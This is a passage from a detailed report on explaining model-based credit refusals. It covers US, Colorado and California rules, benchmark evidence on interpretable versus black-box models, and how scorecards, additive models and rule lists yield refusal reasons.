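| ECOA and Regulation B | Binding | It must give specific principal reasons |
| FCRA | Binding | It must disclose a credit score it used and the key factors |
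| Official commentary on Regulation B | In force, amended in July 2026 | It has protection from civil liability if it follows the commentary in good faith |
| Sample notices | In force | It meets the duty to give reasons if it uses them properly |
| Circulars of 2022 and 2023 | Withdrawn in May 2025 | It has no duty under them, although a court may find their reasoning persuasive |

A lender that picks its reasons using one of the two comparisons named in the commentary, and otherwise follows the commentary in good faith, has a statutory defence if someone sues. The circulars stated that lenders with opaque models had to comply, but gave no comparable method for doing so.

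The risk of federal enforcement did change in 2025. The bureau announced that it would reduce its enforcement to what the statutes require. Applicants can also sue, and the bureau pointed out that other federal agencies and the states had overlapping powers.

### The 2026 rule and the motive to look inside a model

In April 2026 the bureau made a larger change to Regulation B, removing the "effects test" that the regulation had endorsed since 1977. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately hurt a protected group, even if the lender meant no harm. Its defence was to show a legitimate business need that it couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The new rule, in force since 21 July 2026, states that ECOA doesn't provide for this test. In the bureau's view, a neutral criterion is now unlawful only if the lender designed or applied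 it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

The rule did not change the duty to give notice. The National Consumer Law Center strongly opposes the rule, but its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists adverse action notices among the provisions left unchanged. The amended commentary also keeps the earlier wording on how to choose and describe reasons.

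But the rule weakens one motive for inspecting a model. Suppose the points for time with the current bank cause recent immigrants to be refused loans more often than other people. Under the effects test, a lender had good reason to find this out and look for an alternative. It could delete that row from the points table, rescore past applicants and compare approvals and defaults. Under the new rule, the bureau would object only if the lender had chosen or used the row to disadvantage people of a particular national origin.

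In *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the law firm Venable expects some lenders outside the mortgage market to test less because internal analyses could become evidence in litigation. A lender that changes its model to help one group may also face a claim from another. Venable thinks the rule may also encourage experiments with unusual inputs and machine learning.

A readable model can help or hurt a lender under a test of intent. It helps an honest lender show what each input did, although the lender still needs records of why it chose the input. It also makes it harder for a lender to claim ignorance. If the lender can see that one row of the model works as a proxy for national origin and keeps it, a claimant can use that to build a case, whereas a lender whose model has a thousand trees might say that nobody noticed. On this point, the new rule gives lenders a reason not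 to look. The notice duty gives them a reason to look, because a lender can't accurately state the reasons for a refusal without finding out what its model did.

Lenders would be unwise to stop testing altogether. The effects test still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and several large states have similar rules for other credit. Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that unintended disparities may be unlawful there. Applicants can also ask a federal court to read ECOA differently from the bureau, though Venable notes that no federal appeals court appears to have decisively held that the Act allows claims based on discriminatory effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the whole rule set aside. ECOA claims have a five-year time limit, so a future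 administration might examine the controls a lender uses today.

In November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies that make lending unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). These records seem more sensible grounds for a decision than the hour of an application, and a lender could easily name either in a notice. An applicant who reads "rental history" learns which factor counted, but not whether it was a proxy for something else. Barr's remarks don't bind lenders, and they carry less legal weight under ECOA now that the bureau looks for intent.

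PYMNTS adds that an applicant's rights depend on how the lender obtained the rental record. If it came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied it. If the applicant provided the record, the lender has no such duty but must still name rental history if it was a principal reason for the refusal.

### Colorado and California

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only credit. Federal law does not require a private employer to give a comparable statement of reasons when it rejects someone on the basis of a model, so state law can matter more to a job applicant than to a borrower.

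Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, covering areas such as employment, lending, housing and insurance. It would have required a firm that used a high-risk system in an adverse decision to state the principal reasons, how far and in what way the system contributed, and what data it used. The state postponed the law and then re-enacted it as SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. Notices that firms prepared for the 2024 version may not meet the new requirements.

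California's privacy regulator has issued rules for businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law. By 1 January 2027, a business that already uses automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, must give people an explanation on request. The business must describe the logic well enough for the person to understand how the technology processed their data to produce an output about them, and how the business used that output in the decision. This requirement is closer to the European right of access than to a list of four reasons. A business using the points table could meet much of it by sending the person their own three scores.

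The Californian duty applies only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so an employer can avoid it if a recruiter understands the model's output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the result. A business may also withhold trade secrets without first submitting them to an authority or a court, a step the GDPR would require. The state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy statute, which includes most of what a bank collects for a car loan. A car loan applicant would therefore usually have to rely on the federal notice, while a job applicant whom the same bank rejected using a model could ask how the model worked.

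## Testing whether an interpretable model is accurate enough

European, UK and US law let firms choose their models, so a lender will usually weigh the legal advantages of an interpretable model against any loss of accuracy. It can measure that loss by testing interpretable and black-box models on its own past loans. Published benchmarks give a rough idea of the loss to expect, but the loss varies too much between datasets for benchmarks to replace the test.

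### Running the comparison

The lender should train both models on the same applications and inputs. It should split the data by date, for example by training on loans from 2022 and 2023, adjusting the models on loans from early 2024 and keeping late 2024 for one final test. A random split would put loans from the same months in both the training and test data, so a model's test score would benefit from patterns that may be gone by the time the lender uses the model.

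The usual measure of how well a model ranks applicants is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as a greater risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The opaque model needs tuning, which means trying many settings and keeping those that do best on data outside the training set. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tried 200 random settings for most models in *TabArena*, a public benchmark of 51 datasets. On its dataset of German credit applicants, they compared XGBoost, a popular program for building large tree ensembles, with the explainable boosting machine (EBM). The EBM is an additive model that learns a curve for each input and can add terms for pairs of inputs. With default settings, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.783 and the EBM had 0.790. After tuning,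 XGBoost led by 0.792 to 0.782. A lender that skipped the tuning would have concluded that the EBM was more accurate, although both gaps were smaller than the variation between test splits.

A weak interpretable model distorts the comparison just as much, so the lender should try several. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually performed best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at predicting yes/no outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably indicate which method would do best. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and small trees, then trying additive models before more complex ones, and measuring how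 much performance improves at each step.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks applicants by risk. If a model doubled everyone's estimated risk, its AUC would stay the same, but a lender that set interest rates from those estimates would overcharge. The lender therefore also has to check that the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 10% of applicants with an estimated risk of 10% default. The Brier score partly reflects calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so a lower score is better.

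A model can rank applicants well but estimate their probabilities of default poorly. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. A logistic regression had a useful AUC of 0.734, but its Brier score of 0.162 was worse than the roughly 0.129 (0.152 × 0.848) that predicting 15.2% for every applicant would have scored. Training on data with extra defaulters can cause this, and a lender can often correct the probabilities without changing the ranking.

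### From AUC to money

Of Alcarva's models, a neural network had the highest AUC, at 0.792. A gap of 0.058 in AUC means little to a finance director until someone expresses it in terms of loans.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, 15% of them would default, and the lender approves the 7,000 with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose also that the risk scores of defaulters and repayers follow bell curves of the same width. The AUC then determines how many defaulters the lender approves.

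| | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| Defaults among 7,000 approvals | about 626 | about 501 |
| Approvals if the lender tolerates only 501 defaults | about 6,240 | 7,000 |

The weaker model leads to about 125 more defaults. At a loss of €4,000 each, that is €500,000. If the lender keeps defaults at 501 instead, it has to turn away about 760 more people, all of whom would have repaid. The lender can compare either figure with the cost of explaining and checking an opaque model.

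It helps to decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for a simpler model. Rudin builds this trade-off into the training of some models by adding a penalty for each extra rule. With a penalty of 0.01, the model gains a rule only if the rule lowers its error rate on the training data by at least one percentage point.

However, the gap Alcarva reports does not show how much accuracy a lender would lose by choosing an interpretable model, because logistic regression is one of the simplest interpretable models. The abstract lists no modern additive models among those compared, and one such model, an EBM, might have closed much of the gap.

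### Rudin's argument

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data are properly prepared and form a table with meaningful columns. Her examples include COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but on data from one Florida county, three rules using only age, sex and past offences had similar error rates to it.

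She also argues that readability can raise accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and rebuilding the models. A lender can measure this gain, which a benchmark with fixed data would miss, if it gives its analysts time to correct the data and rebuild the model.

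Rudin's example from lending is the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which FICO ran in 2018 with Google and several universities. The organisers supplied credit histories and told entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Her team submitted an additive model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. By her account, interpretable models did as well on these data as opaque ones. In a later statement to the US Senate, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, she reports that newer methods produced models that fit on an index card and matched deep learning on the same data. These results all come from one dataset and are reported by a researcher who competed in the challenge.

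Rudin uses the idea of a Rashomon set to explain why such models might be common. If the best available model has an error of *L*, the set contains every model with an error of at most *L* + *ε*, where *ε* is a small tolerance. Loan data are limited and noisy. Two people with identical records can have different luck, and no model can distinguish them from those records, so many different models can come within *ε* of the best. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some models that a simpler function can approximate closely, and that function may then be in the set too. This is a reason to look for an accurate simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular lender's data.

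When the Rashomon set is large, the reasons a lender gives can also depend on which model it chose. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that equally accurate additive models can learn different or contradictory patterns. The lender might refuse the car-loan applicant because of debt under one points table, refuse because of late payments under a second, and approve the loan under a third. Each explanation would be faithful to the table used. The lender should therefore record why it chose one table over the others, since accuracy alone can't justify the choice.

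### What newer benchmarks show

If noise is what makes simple models competitive, they should do well on loan defaults and worse on outcomes that the inputs determine almost completely. Erickson and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The table gives the AUC for each type of model after they tuned it and blended several versions of it.

| Dataset | Linear model | EBM | Best boosted trees | Best single type of model |
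|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| German credit | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| Insurance purchases | 0.736 | 0.761 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Airline customer satisfaction | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Boosted trees are ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. On the credit card data, switching from a linear model to an EBM raised the score by 0.039, and switching from the EBM to boosted trees added only 0.001. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, the first switch would prevent about 84 defaults per 10,000 applications and the second about two. On the German data, the EBM trailed by 0.009, but results varied by about 0.02 between splits.

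The airline data are much less noisy. The EBM put 1.4% of pairs in the wrong order, almost three times the 0.5% for boosted trees. It did worse still at predicting some quantities. Its typical error was 18% larger than that of LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, on diamond prices and a third larger on the noise of an aircraft wing section. All of these data come in tables, so having tabular data doesn't guarantee that a simple model will be accurate enough. An insurer that predicts the size of claims shouldn't rely on results for loan defaults.

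Since 2025, tabular foundation models have raised the standard that an interpretable model has to meet. These are large neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A lender supplies its past loans as examples, and the network predicts new cases without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, for 99 versions of models on the TabArena datasets. A model with a 400-point lead over another should beat it about ten times for every loss.

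| | EBM | LightGBM | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo for predicting categories | 1,302 | 1,416 | 1,929 |
| Elo for predicting quantities | 1,150 | 1,515 | 2,395 |

On the categorical datasets, these ratings imply that LightGBM beats the EBM about two times in three, and that the best foundation model beats it about 97% of the time. But Elo counts wins, not their size, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.1. On a second measure in the same results, which does account for size, the best model on each categorical dataset had on average 22% less error than the EBM and 19% less than LightGBM. By that measure, the EBM was close to LightGBM, and both were well behind the best models.

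*TabTune* (2025) also reports that foundation models typically beat boosted trees by two to four percentage points of accuracy. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), tuned CatBoost, a third boosted-tree program, didn't come first on any of the 51 datasets. Rudin wrote her 2018 paper before these foundation models existed, and her general claim about tabular data is harder to defend now, though it holds up better for credit. On the credit card data, TabICL, a foundation model from 2025, reached 0.788, only 0.004 above the EBM. A lender should still include a 2026 foundation model in its own test.

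A lender can also use a foundation model to improve a readable one. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, searched a foundation model for important combinations of inputs and added four to an EBM. When predicting quantities on small datasets, the EBM had an average rank of 2.3 among six models, ahead of XGBoost at 3.3 but behind the foundation model at 1.6. Each added combination makes the EBM harder to read, because a customer would need to understand how two or three inputs work together.

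TabArena splits data only at random, which makes prediction easier than it is for a lender assessing next year's applicants. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, includes splits by time, but none of the 41 methods that Cheng and colleagues list for it is an EBM. It is therefore unclear how well additive models perform over time compared with the newest opaque ones, so a lender has good reason to split its own data by date.

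Complex models have a much clearer advantage on images, speech and text. Rudin accepts this in her Senate statement, but argues that designers can often make neural networks for images interpretable too. One such network identifies birds by comparing parts of a photo with typical examples. She reports that networks of this kind are about as accurate as the opaque networks they are based on.

Raw bank transactions fall in between. An analyst can turn them into columns such as "months with an overdraft" for an additive model, but this may lose information about the order and timing of payments. TabArena leaves out data that didn't originate as tables, so it is little help with transactions. A lender like the Dutch bank that fed transactions into its credit model would have to test an additive model with hand-made columns against a network that takes the full sequence of transactions as input.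 If the network, rather than an analyst, produced the columns, the additive model might be more accurate, but its inputs could be as meaningless to a customer as "customer segment 14".

### Readable models can still disadvantage a group

The comparison should also cover how each model treats different groups. Alcarva's logistic regression used no sensitive characteristics, yet it approved a group defined by ethnicity and socioeconomic position at 67% of the rate for other applicants. Among people who would have repaid, the group's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower. Reading the model's weights wouldn't have revealed this disparity, because it also depends on how the inputs are distributed across the groups.

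The neural network was more accurate and less equal, with a ratio of 58%. Alcarva then tried to reduce the disparity. Giving some training cases more weight raised the ratio to 85% and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Another method, which penalises a model if a person's group can be predicted from its output, raised the ratio to 84%, with an AUC of 0.765. That adjusted model was more accurate and more equal than the unadjusted logistic regression, so fairness was not a good reason for a lender to choose the readable model.

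Chang and colleagues found that additive models with very few inputs can miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups. An unequal approval rate doesn't prove discrimination, though. The French banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), stresses that deciding whether a disparity is discrimination requires a judgement about norms and context.

### If an equally accurate interpretable model existed

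Even if the lender's test shows that an EBM is as accurate as its thousand-tree model, the rules on explanations don't forbid keeping the trees.

Rudin has proposed two rules that would change this, though neither has been adopted. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. She suggests that selling an opaque model in such a case could count as false advertising. In her Senate statement she asked for this rule, naming bail, parole, many healthcare decisions and home loans. The weaker rule would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods were.

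A ban would need a definition of "equally accurate". On the credit card data, the gap of 0.001 between the EBM and boosted trees is well within the variation between splits. But if the gap were real, it would mean roughly 220 extra defaults per million applications under the earlier assumptions, costing nearly €900,000, and a large lender would not consider the two models equally accurate. The weaker rule doesn't need a definition, because it only requires firms to publish the figures.

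Under existing law, the alternative model matters indirectly. In the EU, a lender that had an equally accurate readable model would find it even harder to blame complexity for a poor explanation. In a US mortgage case, a claimant relying on the effects test can point to a less harmful alternative, whether or not it is readable. Alcarva's logistic regression had a smaller disparity than the neural network, but a lender could object that it was much less accurate. The claimant would have a stronger case with the adjusted neural network.

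A lender that compared an interpretable model with an opaque one and found that the opaque model would save €500,000 a year can give a reason for choosing it. If the lender never made the comparison, it can't show that it needed an opaque model. If it found no difference and chose the opaque model anyway, the other side in a dispute can use the lender's test report as evidence against it.

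## Building an interpretable model and drawing reasons from it

A lender that chooses an interpretable model must also choose its design, which affects the reasons the lender can give. For example, a hypothetical credit card company uses a model that starts everyone at 500 points, adds points for four inputs and approves anyone who reaches 620. One applicant earns 20 points for credit utilisation (the share of their credit limits they are using), 10 for missed payments, 15 for length of credit history and 40 for their ratio of debt to income. Their total is 585, so the company turns them down.

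### Points scorecards

The simplest design that produces such numbers is a scorecard, like the car lender's points table. US stores and finance companies began scoring credit in the late 1950s, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), and a typical model has eight to fifteen inputs. The developer first divides each input into bands, such as utilisation below 50%, from 50% to 90%, and above 90%.

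Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, show where the points come from, using public data on borrowers. Once the bands are in place, the developer calculates a weight of evidence (WoE) for each one:

WoE = ln(*r* / *d*)

Here *r* is the fraction of all repayers who fall in the band, and *d* is the fraction of all defaulters who do. The lowest income band contained 13.1% of the repayers and 17.6% of the defaulters, so its WoE was ln(0.131 / 0.176), or about −0.30. A logistic regression then finds one coefficient for each input, and the developer converts the result into points:

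points = (*D* / ln 2) × coefficient × WoE

*D* is the number of points that doubles the odds of repayment. Poretschkin and Naeven set it at 20. The band for two or more payments that were 30 to 59 days late had a WoE of −1.895. With a coefficient of 1, a borrower in that band would have lost 55 points. One of the scorecards deducts only 28, presumably because it has other rows for late payments and the regression spreads the effect among them. If the card company used the same scale, the 35-point gap would mean the applicant's odds of repaying were about 3.4 times lower than those of someone who just passed.

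A reader can redo the sum and check whether the points in each row rise or fall in a sensible order. Developers usually insist on such an order and on at least 5% of cases in every band. They often make an exception for people with no loans, whose repayment habits a lender knows little about. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes analysts checking automatically chosen bands one input at a time, which is slow but helps them catch implausible patterns. But a basic scorecard cannot represent inputs that work together, so the applicant gets 20 points for utilisation whether or not they have missed payments.

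Whole-number points are easy to add, but careless rounding can damage the model. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of six coefficients, 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Three inputs drop out, and the strongest counts the same as each of the next two. The paper's program first looks for small sets of inputs that fit well. It then multiplies the coefficients by various constants before rounding them one at a time to keep the fit as close as possible. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) warns that rounding and scaling can spoil a model's calibration in ways that are hard to repair, so a lender should test the finished scorecard as well as the regression behind it.

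It is unclear whether every scorecard is an AI system under the EU's AI Act. The Act covers only systems that can "infer", and on one reading the Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude ordinary regression. Poretschkin and Naeven built one scorecard by hand and let an algorithm choose the bands and inputs for another. Their AUCs were nearly equal (0.850 and 0.852), but the second is much more likely to count as AI because the data determined its structure. Merging two similar bands afterwards would not change that, but replacing the algorithm's bands with an analyst's own could. A lender with a hand-built scorecard might therefore fall outside the AI Act. It would still owe explanations under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, which do not depend on the definition of AI.

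### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

A scorecard is a special case of an additive model, which has the form:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For a loan, E[y] is the probability of default. The function g turns it into log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment. The baseline b is the same for everyone, and each curve f gives the contribution of one input. In a scorecard, each curve has a few wide steps. Other additive models allow much finer shapes, and a lender can still convert the height of each curve into points.

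The EBM, introduced with the software package *InterpretML* (2019), builds its curves from small decision trees. It fits a tree to the current model's errors using a single input, such as utilisation, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that input's curve. It does the same for missed payments and each of the other inputs, then repeats the whole cycle many times. Because every step is small, the order of the inputs hardly matters.

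An EBM's terms for pairs of inputs have the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ). *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes how they chose the pairs in an earlier version of the method. They first fitted the best model they could with single inputs, then ranked all possible pairs by how well each explained the remaining errors. To decide how many pairs to keep, they used cross-validation, which tests a model repeatedly on data left out of its training. They kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of their 46 inputs.

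A reader can see one graph for each input and one heat map for each pair. Each graph averages zero over the training data, so a developer can delete it without pushing everyone's prediction up or down. But the finer detail means an EBM might give someone with 63% utilisation more points than someone with 61%, and the lender would have to find out whether the difference is real before defending it to a customer. Caruana and colleagues trained their model on 100 resampled versions of the data and drew error bars to show where a curve was unreliable. At ages over 100, for instance, the risk of dying from pneumonia appeared to fall, but there were very few such patients and the error bars were wide.

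### The asthma rule

The best-known case of people finding an error by reading a model also involves pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method that learns readable rules had produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

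The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent such patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to correct this, but they chose logistic regression because they could not tell what else in the networks might need correcting. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by simply changing the weight for asthma.

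Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph that a doctor could delete or redraw. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain showed similar patterns, which the original project had not recognised. The heart-rate graph was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, which led the team to discover that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The records apparently contained a zero for everyone whose pulse seemed normal.

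Besides reading the model, somebody had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and how hospitals treat patients who have both. Whether the pattern is an error also depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) considers the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

A lender could run into the same problem. If its staff had always given people with a past bankruptcy small loans and frequent reminders, those customers might have defaulted less than others, so a new scorecard would award points for bankruptcy. An analyst would probably spot that row. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) makes such a review a step in building the model, because a transparent term may still make no sense to an expert. The developers first train the most accurate EBM they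 can, then remove or add terms on expert advice, accepting that this may make the model less accurate. A lender that edits a row should record who changed it and why, since the points no longer come from the data alone.

### Rule lists and sparse trees

A rule list replaces the sum with a series of questions. The card company might use this one:

1. If the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year, refuse.
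2. Otherwise, if utilisation is above 80%, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

If the applicant fails the first rule, the company can accurately give that as the reason without comparing points. But the applicant may wait a year for the missed payments to drop out, apply again and fail the second rule. The company could also swap the first two rules without changing any decisions, and everyone who fails both would then receive utilisation as the reason instead of missed payments. It would be fairer to check every rule before writing the letter and name each one the applicant failed.

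Rule lists also leave out an applicant's strengths. The Federal Reserve Board contrasts scoring with loan officers who use "hurdles" and may reject an application at the first one it fails. In a scoring system, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The applicant's 40 points for debt-to-income are above average and count towards the score, but the rule list doesn't use them.

A decision tree is more flexible because both answers to a question can lead to further questions. To keep it short enough to read, a developer can penalise each end point, much as Rudin penalises each extra rule, and choose the tree that minimises

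error + λ × number of end points

where λ is the penalty. Many small trees usually come close to the minimum. The method in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists them from the best downwards, within a tolerance the user sets, and can also assess them for fairness. A lender could use such a list to find a tree whose questions it is happy to defend.

Some rule lists must also put the riskiest cases first, with the estimated risk falling at each later rule, so a reader can check the order at a glance. *Falling Trees* (2026) extends this idea to trees, for organisations that need to decide which cases to deal with first.

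### Models that move in one direction

A lender can also require a model to respond to an input in one direction only. For example, it could require that the score never rise when utilisation rises and everything else stays the same. Developers call this a monotonicity constraint. XGBoost and LightGBM enforce it by rejecting any split that would break the rule and limiting the values at the ends of the branches.

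Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, chose the direction of each constraint from economic reasoning and earlier research, checked these directions against the training data only, and left an input unconstrained if the evidence was mixed. The constraints reduced accuracy only slightly where there was plenty of data. With three of eight inputs constrained and about 829,000 loans to train on, the AUC fell by around 0.1%. On data about Polish companies, with 41 of 64 inputs constrained and only 7,352 training cases, it fell by 2.4% on average, and the Brier score worsened by 12.9%.

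Koklev counts this as a gain in interpretability, but a thousand constrained trees are still too complicated to follow. The constraints do mean that the lender can guarantee to a customer that lower utilisation will not reduce their score, provided nothing else changes. But a customer who pays off a card and then closes it also loses its credit limit, so utilisation on the remaining cards may go up.

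### Which reason comes first

The card company's refusal letter has to give the main reasons for the refusal. As with the car loan, US rules let the company find these by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. The averages below are invented.

| Input | Applicant | All applicants | Shortfall | Just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 20 | 55 | 35 | 45 | 25 |
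| Missed payments | 10 | 50 | 40 | 28 | 18 |
| Length of history | 15 | 30 | 15 | 22 | 7 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 40 | 35 | −5 | 25 | −15 |
| Total, with the base of 500 | 585 | 670 | 85 | 620 | 35 |

Missed payments rank as the first reason when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but utilisation ranks first when the comparison is with those who just passed. Both rankings are arithmetically exact. They differ because people who just passed have often missed payments themselves, so the applicant's record stands out less among them.

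The reasons about utilisation and missed payments are not equally useful to the applicant. If a lower utilisation band is worth 55 points, moving into it would add 35 and bring the score to exactly 620. The applicant would need 45 points in the missed-payments row to gain as much, but they can't undo a missed payment and can only wait for it to matter less.

The choice of comparison group can greatly affect the reasons drawn from larger models. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated applicants and compared those a model declined with people who had narrowly passed. Switching from a random selection of these people to those most similar to each applicant changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%. One applicant had a recent serious late payment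 and was using 53% of their credit limit. Late payments were the main reason when this applicant was compared with the random selection, but credit card debt was the main reason when the comparison was with similar people, all of whom had paid late at some point. The model used boosted trees, so the 32% may not apply to scorecards, but a company that uses a scorecard also has to choose a comparison group.

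The lender also has to decide which inputs to merge. The Federal Reserve Board lists both the amount of debt and utilisation under "indebtedness". If the card company merged its two debt rows under that heading, the applicant would be 30 points short of the average for all applicants on the merged row, and 10 short of those who just passed. Missed payments would then come first in both comparisons. Merging inputs is sometimes justified. Sudjianto and Burakov treat card balance, credit limit and utilisation as a single group because any two of them determine the third. But the lender can't tell from the combined figure whether to write that the balance is too high or the limit too low.

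The wording of the reason also matters. "Credit utilisation", "balances too high compared with limits" and "too much debt" could all describe the same 20 points, but "too much debt" would mislead this applicant, whose debt is modest relative to their income.

The company should therefore write down, before it scores anyone, which comparison group it uses and from which months, how it groups inputs, and what phrase goes with each group of inputs. Otherwise a critic could say it picked whichever comparison gave the most convenient reason. It also has to update the averages from time to time, because the people who apply will change.

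### How readable models go wrong

A model can divide credit or blame almost arbitrarily among correlated inputs. If the card company replaced "missed payments" with two very similar inputs, "payments missed this year" and "months since last missed payment", the 40-point shortfall might split into 20 and 20. Utilisation, with a shortfall of 35, would then become the first reason, even though the applicant's record and total score were the same. One of Poretschkin and Naeven's scorecards has separate rows for payments 30 to 59, 60 to 89 and 90 or more days late, which deduct up to 29, 25 and 35 points. A borrower with the worst result in all three loses 89 points for paying late, but no single row shows that total.

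A developer can detect the problem by refitting the model on different samples of the data. If points move back and forth between two inputs while the predictions barely change, the way the model divides points between them means little. Points can also move when the developer adds or removes an input. Caruana and colleagues warn that this would change the graphs for the remaining inputs, and that nobody should read the graphs as showing causes. The lender can drop one of the overlapping inputs, or add up their shortfalls before ranking the reasons.

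Too many interaction terms also make an additive model unreadable. In a second study, Caruana and colleagues used a model with 4,456 terms to predict which of about 200,000 patients would soon return to hospital. They did not try to present the whole model. They showed the six most important terms for each of three patients, and conceded that six terms could not fully describe a patient's case. They still considered the model intelligible, because often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. A doctor with time to study a case may be able to work with that many terms, but a refusal letter with four reasons would omit most of them. Some EBMs also contain terms that combine three or more inputs, and according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), these terms do not appear in the charts of the whole model.

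Even one pairwise term makes it harder to rank reasons. For example, 10 of the 40 points the applicant lacks for missed payments might come from a term that combines missed payments with utilisation. If the company assigns all 10 to missed payments, that reason outranks utilisation by 40 points to 35, but if it splits them equally, utilisation leads by the same margin. The company could avoid the choice by naming the combination in the letter, but "missed payments together with high utilisation" is harder for the applicant to act on. A simple check is to measure how much of a typical refused applicant's shortfall comes from terms that combine inputs. If the share is large, the graphs for single inputs no longer explain most refusals.

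An additive model can also use inputs that nobody can interpret, such as "customer segment 14". If the card company replaced missed payments with a "payment stress index" that another model calculates from hundreds of bank transactions, the applicant would not know which transaction to dispute. A lender can test for this by asking someone in its complaints department to trace one customer's value back to the original records. Ordinary scorecards have a mild form of the problem. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) credits weight-of-evidence coding with helping to keep a scorecard auditable input by input. But a customer cannot understand a value of −1.895 until the lender translates it back into "two or more late payments".

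Inputs that stand in for protected traits are harder to find by reading the table. US lenders may not use race, sex or religion in a credit score, and may use age only in restricted ways. Length of credit history is a standard input, though young adults and recent immigrants can hardly have a long one. According to the Federal Reserve Board, FICO attributes about 15% of its score's predictive accuracy to this input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that notices have to be faithful because a lender could otherwise give a harmless-sounding reason when the real one was a protected characteristic. A company using a scorecard can easily give the real reason, but "length of credit history" or "rental history" doesn't tell the applicant what else the input reflects.

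To find such stand-ins, the lender has to compare the points that different groups receive in each row and test how well all the inputs together predict group membership. Credit records contain no information on race or national origin, so a US lender may have to estimate them. If an input is a strong stand-in, the lender still has to decide whether it predicts repayment well enough, and for good enough reasons, to keep it.

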